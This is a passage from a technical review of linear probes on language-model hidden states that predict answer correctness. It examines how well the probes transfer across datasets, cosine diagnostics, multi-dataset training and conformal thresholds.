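That inference is sound within limits, but a shared component can still exist. In the earlier calculation, the class difference on each dataset was a shared part c of length 1 plus a private cue of length 3. Averaging six such directions keeps all of c and shrinks the combined cue to 3/√6, or 1.22. The averaged direction separates the classes on a seventh dataset by 0.63, compared with 0.32 for a direction from one other dataset and 3.16 for the seventh dataset's own direction. The native probe separates them better because it also uses that dataset's large private cue.

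Azizian and colleagues also compared one probe trained on all seven datasets with the plain sum of the seven native probes. The two performed about equally well, both slightly worse than the native probes. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered destructively in the sum, so the directions must be nearly perpendicular. But directions that partly agree reinforce each other when added, and only opposing directions cancel.

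The loss is small enough to count against the simplest version of their claim. If seven equally long probes were perpendicular and the noise were equal in every direction, summing the probes would divide the separation on each task by √7, and an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to 0.69. The actual loss is smaller, so either the directions overlap more than the cosines suggest, or the noise is far from equal across directions.

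A more complex probe didn't help. Azizian and colleagues built a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with a component that learned which to use for each input. They trained it on six tasks and tested it on the seventh. It did worse than the native linear probe even when they tuned its settings on the test task, and it only matched a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. So the limit came from the training data or the states, not from the linear probe's simplicity.

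Finally, they tried to make the probes safe to use despite the poor transfer. They applied conformal prediction, which uses labeled examples to set a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit. Here the error was accepting a wrong answer as correct, and the limit was 30%.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, mean |
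|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method assumes that the calibration examples resemble the new ones, and on some held-out tasks they didn't. A cautious threshold can contain the harm from a poor ranking but can't improve the ranking. The version of the method designed for several tasks stayed within the limit but rejected about three quarters of the correct answers.

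### Are the directions orthogonal?

A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, which is far from perpendicular. Whether a smaller cosine counts as orthogonal depends on the cosines we would expect between two unrelated probes and between two probes for the same thing.

Unrelated probes can have larger cosines than random vectors do, because a model's states don't fill the space evenly. Random vectors in n dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√n, which is 0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B. A cosine of 0.3 is about 18 times that, but the random baseline is too low. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. Unrelated probes confined to 100 dimensions would typically have cosines near 0.1.

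*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), which scores candidate answers rather than prompts, reports cosines below 0.16 in absolute value between the correctness directions for ARC (factual questions), MMLU (academic subjects) and TruthfulQA in Qwen and Llama. It presents this as evidence that each task has its own dimension for correctness. Cosines of that size could show clear overlap when compared with the 0.017 baseline, but almost none when compared with 0.1.

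Estimation error lowers the cosine between two tasks' directions, even if the true directions are identical. Kamiński and colleagues, who used prompt-final states, compared class-mean directions from two halves of the same dataset and found angles of 14° to 29° between them, or cosines of 0.97 to 0.87. Two different tasks can't be expected to have a higher cosine than that. Directions from logistic regression on a few hundred examples may vary more. Azizian and colleagues base their main argument on raw cosines without such a comparison, so it is unclear what cosine would count as full agreement between their probes.

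Unequal noise is the larger problem because it can make the raw cosine too high or too low. Suppose the classes differ by 2 along coordinate x, where the noise is 1, and don't differ along y.

- If y barely varies, with a noise of 0.01, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8. Both still score an AUROC of 0.92, because y hardly affects either score.
- If y has a noise of 10, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 0.5) have a cosine of 0.89. The first scores 0.92 and the second only 0.61, because even a moderate weight on y swamps the signal.

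The remedy is to compare the probes after whitening the states, which is the same as weighting the cosine by the covariance Σ of the test data:

weighted cosine = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The weighted cosine is 0.999 and 0.27 in the two examples, which matches how the probes behave. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues measured the weighted and raw cosines between post-answer probes for truthfulness. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transferred AUROC, and the raw cosine explained 56%. Ying and colleagues attribute the modest correlation that Azizian and colleagues found to the use of the raw cosine.

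Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the comparison at several layers, on three models and on 24 datasets, including gender classification and sentiment. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while the raw cosine explained between 6% and 72%. Rescaling each coordinate separately, as many probing studies do, didn't fix the problem because it leaves out how the coordinates vary together. On the general language benchmarks, a cosine weighted only by each coordinate's variance explained 0.2% of the variation.

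They also derived why the relationship is so close. Let s be the separation that the transferred probe achieves on the new task, in units of its noise, and z the best separation that any direction could achieve. For balanced classes,

weighted cosine = (s/z) · √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

When z is very large, AUROC rises almost linearly with the weighted cosine, by about 0.056 for each 0.1, whatever the task. All of their datasets had a z above 20, which would make the classes almost perfectly separable. But they estimated z on the same data they used to fit the reference probes, which tends to inflate it.

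Pre-generation predictors are in a different range, with a native AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 that corresponds to a z of about 1 to 1.5. Under the same formula, AUROC in this range rises by only about 0.025 to 0.034 for each 0.1 of weighted cosine, and the slope differs from task to task. In simulations with a z between 0.1 and 2, a single line for all tasks explained only 67% of the variation. The fit also weakens to 79% in the main data when the reference is a class-mean difference, which several pre-generation studies use.

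A weighted cosine is therefore a better diagnostic than a raw one, but nobody has shown that it works as well for prompt-final states. It also needs labeled data from the new task, so it can explain a failure but not predict one. Whitening can change the conclusion. In tests by Kamiński and colleagues, it removed the apparent separation of known unknowns. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also used raw measurements when they found nearly perpendicular directions among narrow factual datasets.

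A low weighted cosine describes only the two fitted probes, so it does not rule out a general direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues point out that such a direction may exist even if no single dataset leads a probe to it. Their probes trained on ordinary factual truth failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user, but a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one.

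### When transfer works in only one direction

Transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other, which the cosine between two probes can't show because it is the same in both directions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports an especially lopsided case with post-answer probes on Gemma 3 27B. The model answered a question, saw its own answer again, and had to say whether it was correct, with Y or N. The probe read the newline right after the answer, before the request to check it, and predicted the model's verdict rather than whether the answer was right.

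The study used 7,227 trivia questions and 3,395 items from MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). It included only the neutral MNLI items, because the model rarely doubted its answers on the others.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Native AUROC | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | TriviaQA | 0.934 | 0.986 | 89% |
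| TriviaQA | MNLI | 0.587 | 0.868 | 24% |

The cosine between the two probes was 0.132. If the noise were equal in every direction, this would imply an AUROC of 0.61 for the MNLI probe on trivia and 0.56 for the trivia probe on MNLI. The actual AUROC was close to this on MNLI but much higher on trivia. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe picked up a general signal of whether an answer is acceptable, which is also present for trivia answers, while the trivia probe relied on features specific to trivia.

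A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the class averages differ by c on one task and by c + a on the other, where c has length 1 and a is a perpendicular cue of length 3. With noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, the probe trained on c alone has an AUROC of 0.76 on the task with the cue, while the probe trained on c + a has an AUROC of 0.59 on the task without it. The cosine between the two probes is 0.32, but the classes are farther apart on the task with the cue, so more of the gap remains when it is measured along the other task's probe.

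Unequal noise can widen the difference. The MNLI probe may put weight on directions in which trivia states hardly vary, which would do no harm on trivia. The trivia probe may put weight on directions in which MNLI states vary for reasons unrelated to the verdict, which would obscure the shared signal. The weighted cosine uses the test data's covariance, so it can change when the training and test tasks are swapped. If each native probe is the best possible, the AUROCs imply a weighted cosine of about 0.8 on trivia and 0.25 on MNLI.

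The mix of training examples may also matter. Gemma rejected only about 9% of its trivia answers but more than half of its MNLI answers, so the two probes trained on very different shares of rejected answers. Too few informative failures may also have limited GPT-OSS-20B's probes trained on GSM8K.

The choice of label affects transfer even when probes read the same token. Kumaran and colleagues trained a second pair of probes, one on trivia and one on MNLI, to predict whether the model's new answer would be right after it had changed a wrong one. On the tasks they were trained on, the probes had AUROCs of 0.621 for trivia and 0.862 for MNLI. The MNLI probe scored 0.477 on trivia, and the trivia probe scored 0.547 on MNLI. The cosine similarity between the two probes was 0.027. Whether a model can correct an answer probably depends on what it knows about the subject, so the two tasks would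 have little in common.

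## Does training on many datasets produce a general predictor?

A predictor trained on several datasets usually works better on a new dataset than one trained on a single dataset. The gain is largest when the training data include something similar to the new task. However, a threshold set on the old tasks still tends to fail on the new one. The largest gains also come from probes that read the model's internal state after an answer is already in the text.

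### How variety could help

Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that the class difference on each dataset is a shared component of length 1 plus a private cue of length 3, and that all the cues are perpendicular. Averaging the directions from n datasets keeps the shared component and shrinks the cue to 3/√n. On a new dataset, the averaged direction then separates the classes by

separation = 1 / √(1 + 9/n)

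With noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2).

| Training datasets | Separation on a new dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Native probe | 3.16 | 0.99 |

Training on more datasets raises the AUROC, but cannot raise it above 0.76, the AUROC of the shared component alone. A jointly trained probe can therefore capture everything the datasets share and still perform much worse than the native probe.

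The cues cancel only if they differ between datasets. In both SelfAware and KUQ, the two classes differ in writing style in the same way, so training on both would reinforce that cue.

Pooling datasets can also create a cue that is absent from each one alone, as the mix of tasks did in RAGTruth. If a model answers 90% of one dataset correctly and 20% of another of the same size, a probe that only recognizes the dataset reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on the pooled data. Giving every dataset the same share of successes removes this cue.

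Leave-one-dataset-out training, in which a researcher trains a probe on all the datasets but one and tests it on the one left out, shows whether the probe works on questions from a new source. It doesn't necessarily show whether the probe works on a new kind of task. If the collection includes both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, leaving one out still leaves a similar dataset in the training data. A stricter version leaves out every dataset of the same kind. Neither version shows which training dataset made the probe succeed, and a collection of four datasets gives only four tests, however many questions each dataset contains.

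### Training on trivia and three other tasks

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of training a pre-generation predictor on a mix of datasets in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They added an extra output to a language model and trained it to estimate the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. The estimate is made at the last token of the question, before the model generates an answer. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the fraction that were correct as the target.

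The researchers adjusted the weights of the whole network while training this predictor, so it isn't a probe in the usual sense. The training could have built the signal into the network, and the results therefore don't show that the original model's prompt-final state contained it.

They trained one version of their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, on TriviaQA alone, and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, a story-completion test. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25.

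| Tested on | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Training the predictor on four tasks instead of one doubled its margin over chance on GSM8K, from 0.124 to 0.252. GSM8K is the only task that neither version had trained on. The gains on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python show only that training on a task helps with that task.

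The trivia-only score of 0.624 on GSM8K is slightly above the 0.50 to 0.60 that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got with a class-mean direction. The model in this experiment also wrote out its reasoning, which theirs probably didn't. So fine-tuning a whole network on trivia did little to help prediction transfer from recalling facts to solving word problems.

The gain on GSM8K may not have come from variety, because one of the added tasks is arithmetic and word problems consist largely of arithmetic. Kadavath and colleagues compared only these two training sets, so they can't separate the effect of training on four tasks from that of training on a task similar to GSM8K. A version trained on only trivia and arithmetic would help distinguish these effects.

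Training on the extra tasks changed the errors in the predicted probabilities but did not remove them. On GSM8K, the trivia-only version was mostly underconfident and the four-task version was overconfident. With a 50% threshold for answering, the trivia-only version would have led a user to abstain too often, and the four-task version too rarely. On LAMBADA, the trivia-only version gave low probabilities to almost everything, which explains its Brier score of 0.431.

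The four-task predictor seems to respond to more than the type of question. When the researchers added part of a worked solution to each GSM8K problem, the predicted probability of success generally rose as the hint got longer, and it rose more consistently for the four-task version. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised the prediction less, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it, so the added length can't explain the effect.

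The predictor may in large part measure how hard a question is for any model. The researchers trained predictors for two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but different pretraining data, and looked at trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. A's predictor gave an average probability of 0.463 to the questions that only A got right and 0.408 to those that only B got right. B's predictor gave 0.477 to the questions that only B got right and 0.409 to those that only A got right. The predictors contain information specific to each model, but the differences are small.

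### Joint training after a supplied answer

*The Confidence Manifold* reports much larger gains from joint training, but its probes classify existing answers instead of forecasting behavior. They read the last token of text that already contains the question and a right or wrong answer from the dataset. Because the model didn't write that answer, this is even further from pre-generation prediction than probing the model's own finished answer.

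The study first trained probes on TruthfulQA alone and tested them on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (factual claims to verify). It then left out each of these three in turn and trained on the other two plus TruthfulQA. Before fitting, it compressed each state to five numbers chosen for how strongly they vary with the label. The table gives averages over the three test sets for the instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. The native averages come from a separate run that kept eight numbers per state, so the shares in the last column are approximate.

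| Model | Native AUROC | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained jointly | Margin kept, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.870 | 0.621 | 0.729 | 62% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.898 | 0.532 | 0.848 | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.901 | 0.648 | 0.799 | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.912 | 0.394 | 0.806 | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.934 | 0.660 | 0.905 | 93% |

The native scores show that the states carry a signal on each dataset, so the low scores in the third column must come from the probe's direction. Joint training raised AUROC on SciQ and CommonsenseQA by 0.31 and 0.28 for Qwen2-7B, 0.42 and 0.33 for Mistral, and 0.24 and 0.23 for Llama 3.2 3B. The averages imply that Llama gained nothing on FEVER. Mistral's gains are the largest but the least certain, because its transfer scores varied by about 0.20 between runs.

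Three older GPT-2 models, which had no instruction tuning, reached only 0.50 to 0.56 after joint training, although their native probes averaged 0.68 to 0.73. They are also the smallest models in the test, so their size or their lack of instruction tuning could explain the result.

Using TruthfulQA as the single training set probably exaggerates the benefit of training on varied datasets. Its wrong answers are common misconceptions that a model may rate as correct. The study also asked Qwen2-7B directly whether each supplied answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. This method reached 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, but 0.48 on TruthfulQA. On the first three datasets, then, the answers the model rates as correct are nearly always correct. Adding two of them to the training set gives the probe examples of the relationship it needs on the third.

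The untrained question averaged 0.936 on the three datasets, higher than the 0.905 for the jointly trained Qwen2-7B probe. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that joint training mostly recovered information that could already be obtained by asking the model.

The study's average also leaves out HaluEval, the dataset on which transfer was worst, because its questions, passages and answers are structured differently from those in the other datasets. The probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, while probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98 or more. The difference in structure is a good reason to expect poor transfer, but a general predictor would have to handle such a dataset.

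In a final check on CommonsenseQA, the study had Qwen2-7B choose an answer letter itself and applied the same method to the resulting state. The AUROC was 0.688, compared with 0.957 for supplied answers, so about 41% of the margin above chance remained. A probe that reads the state before the answer would have to predict the same kind of errors from even less information.

### Do the results conflict with the failed mixtures?

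Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on all but one dataset. These probes performed well below probes trained on the held-out dataset itself, whichever dataset was held out. The two studies differ in most of the ways that could affect the results.

| | *The Confidence Manifold* | Azizian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Four sets of general questions and claims | Seven, from trivia to biology and mathematics |
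| Answers | Supplied by the dataset, right and wrong in pairs | Written by the model |
| Position read | Last token of the supplied answer | End of the model's answer |
| Probe | Fitted to five numbers per state | Fitted to the full state |
| Main comparison | Probe trained on TruthfulQA alone | Native probe |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the last row. *The Confidence Manifold* emphasizes how much joint training improves on training with one badly matched dataset, whereas Azizian and colleagues emphasize how far a joint probe falls short of one trained on the target. The same probe can show both the improvement and the shortfall. In *The Confidence Manifold*, joint probes for four of the five instruction-tuned models also fell clearly short of native ones, keeping 62% to 87% of the margin, while the probe for Qwen2-7B came close.

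The remaining difference probably reflects how hard the tests were. *The Confidence Manifold* pairs right and wrong answers, so every dataset has the same share of each and the probe gains nothing by recognizing the dataset. Azizian and colleagues labeled the model's own answers. If a model does well on simple arithmetic and badly on obscure facts, a probe trained on pooled datasets can use the dataset to predict whether an answer is right. Their biology dataset also wasn't closely similar to any other in the collection, while the held-out datasets in *The Confidence Manifold* resembled some of the training datasets.

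The compression may have helped too. For Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA using all 3,584 numbers scored 0.50 on SciQ and 0.47 on CommonsenseQA. A probe using only five scored 0.64 and 0.61. A probe that uses fewer numbers is less able to learn cues specific to its training set, whether that set is one dataset or several. But the sparse probes of Azizian and colleagues overlapped little between tasks, so restricting a probe doesn't guarantee that it finds a direction shared across tasks.

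Repeating the seven-task experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each dataset would show how much of its failure came from differences in success rates. Even then, neither study would provide much evidence about the model's states at the end of the prompt, because both take their readings after an answer.

### Leaving out a whole kind of unanswerable question

Kamiński and colleagues ran the stricter version of the test on the prompt-final state. They used four datasets: SUM and UMWP for mathematics, SQuAD 2.0 for passages, and SelfAware for known unknowns. They trained one probe on the pooled datasets from two of these three kinds and applied it to the third without refitting. For example, they trained a probe on SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware and tested it on the two mathematics datasets. The table gives the AUROCs for five of their models.

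| Model | Mathematics left out | Passages left out | Known unknowns left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.796 | 0.936 | 0.850 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.731 | 0.920 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.780 | 0.939 | 0.812 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.671 | 0.869 | 0.680 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.665 | 0.900 | 0.770 |

Native probes for these models averaged 0.94 to 0.98. Relative to those averages, the pooled probes kept 84% to 92% of the margin on passages but only 37% to 62% on mathematics. These are good results for probes tested on a kind of question they weren't trained on. Each dataset had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so recognizing the dataset wouldn't have helped.

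The researchers warn that the scores are an upper bound, because they tested every layer and reported the one that did best on the held-out kind of question. In the four smaller models, only one to four layers came within 0.02 of the best score. Someone picking a layer without labels from the new kind of question would probably do noticeably worse.

Pooling also did not clearly improve on a well-chosen single dataset. Single-dataset probes scored 0.66 to 0.94 when transferred between the mathematics sets and SQuAD, at a layer chosen without looking at transfer. The pooled probes scored 0.67 to 0.80 on mathematics, even at the most favorable layer. Adding SelfAware to SQuAD may have contributed little except SelfAware's writing style.

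Thresholds remained a problem after pooling. The gate that refused nearly all mathematics questions and no SQuAD questions used these pooled probes. Kamiński and colleagues tried nine thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 on two models. They counted a response as correct if the model refused an unanswerable question or answered an answerable one correctly. For Qwen3.5-9B, the best threshold gave 60.3% correct responses, while a one-line instruction to abstain gave 63.6%. For Granite, the figures were 54.9% and 61.1%.

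### Hundreds of datasets

Ji and colleagues used over 700 datasets, far more than the studies above, to predict hallucination from the last token of the query. Their probes transferred poorly between question answering and translation, so training on many datasets of one kind of task didn't produce a predictor that worked on another kind. They don't report training a probe on a mixture of tasks and testing it on a new one.

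*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) looked for one boundary that separates true from false across many tasks, using the model's internal states after a statement or an answer. Kamiński and colleagues cite it as evidence that such detectors generalize only partially. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found a single probe that worked on all their datasets, but they had trained it on every one of them, so a new task could still need a different direction.

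### Changing the label or the prompt

Another approach is to train on a label that means the same thing everywhere. Semantic entropy is a candidate. A researcher samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where each p is a group's share of the answers. Five answers with the same meaning give 0, while a split of four to one gives 0.50. The label needs no reference answers, so a researcher can compute it for any task where software can judge whether two answers agree.

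The evidence on transfer is mixed. According to Azizian and colleagues, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on semantic entropy were less sensitive to the choice of layer when moved to new tasks. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, but gives no scores for them. Semantic entropy itself had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, where models often confidently repeat misconceptions.

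A probe trained on this label would predict whether the model's answers will vary, which helps catch guesses. It would miss confident errors, as Sadeghi and Becker's correctness probe also tended to. TruthfulQA is designed to elicit such errors, so it is an unusually hard test, and the label may do better on ordinary trivia.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, tried to make a model's internal states more alike across topics. They gave Llama 2 7B true and false statements on six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and compared the class-mean directions at the last token. The average cosine between topics was 0.46, and it rose to 0.79 when they added a question asking whether the statement was correct. The question probably leads the model to prepare a yes-or-no answer, which it represents similarly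 whatever the topic.

These are raw cosines, which can mislead, and the statement is already in the text. A pre-generation version would ask the model whether it can answer the question, then read the model's state at the end of that request. Kadavath and colleagues tried something close to this by training a model to state its confidence as a percentage. They hoped that showing it a few examples from a new task would improve its predictions on that task, but early experiments found no major gains, so they used the extra output instead.
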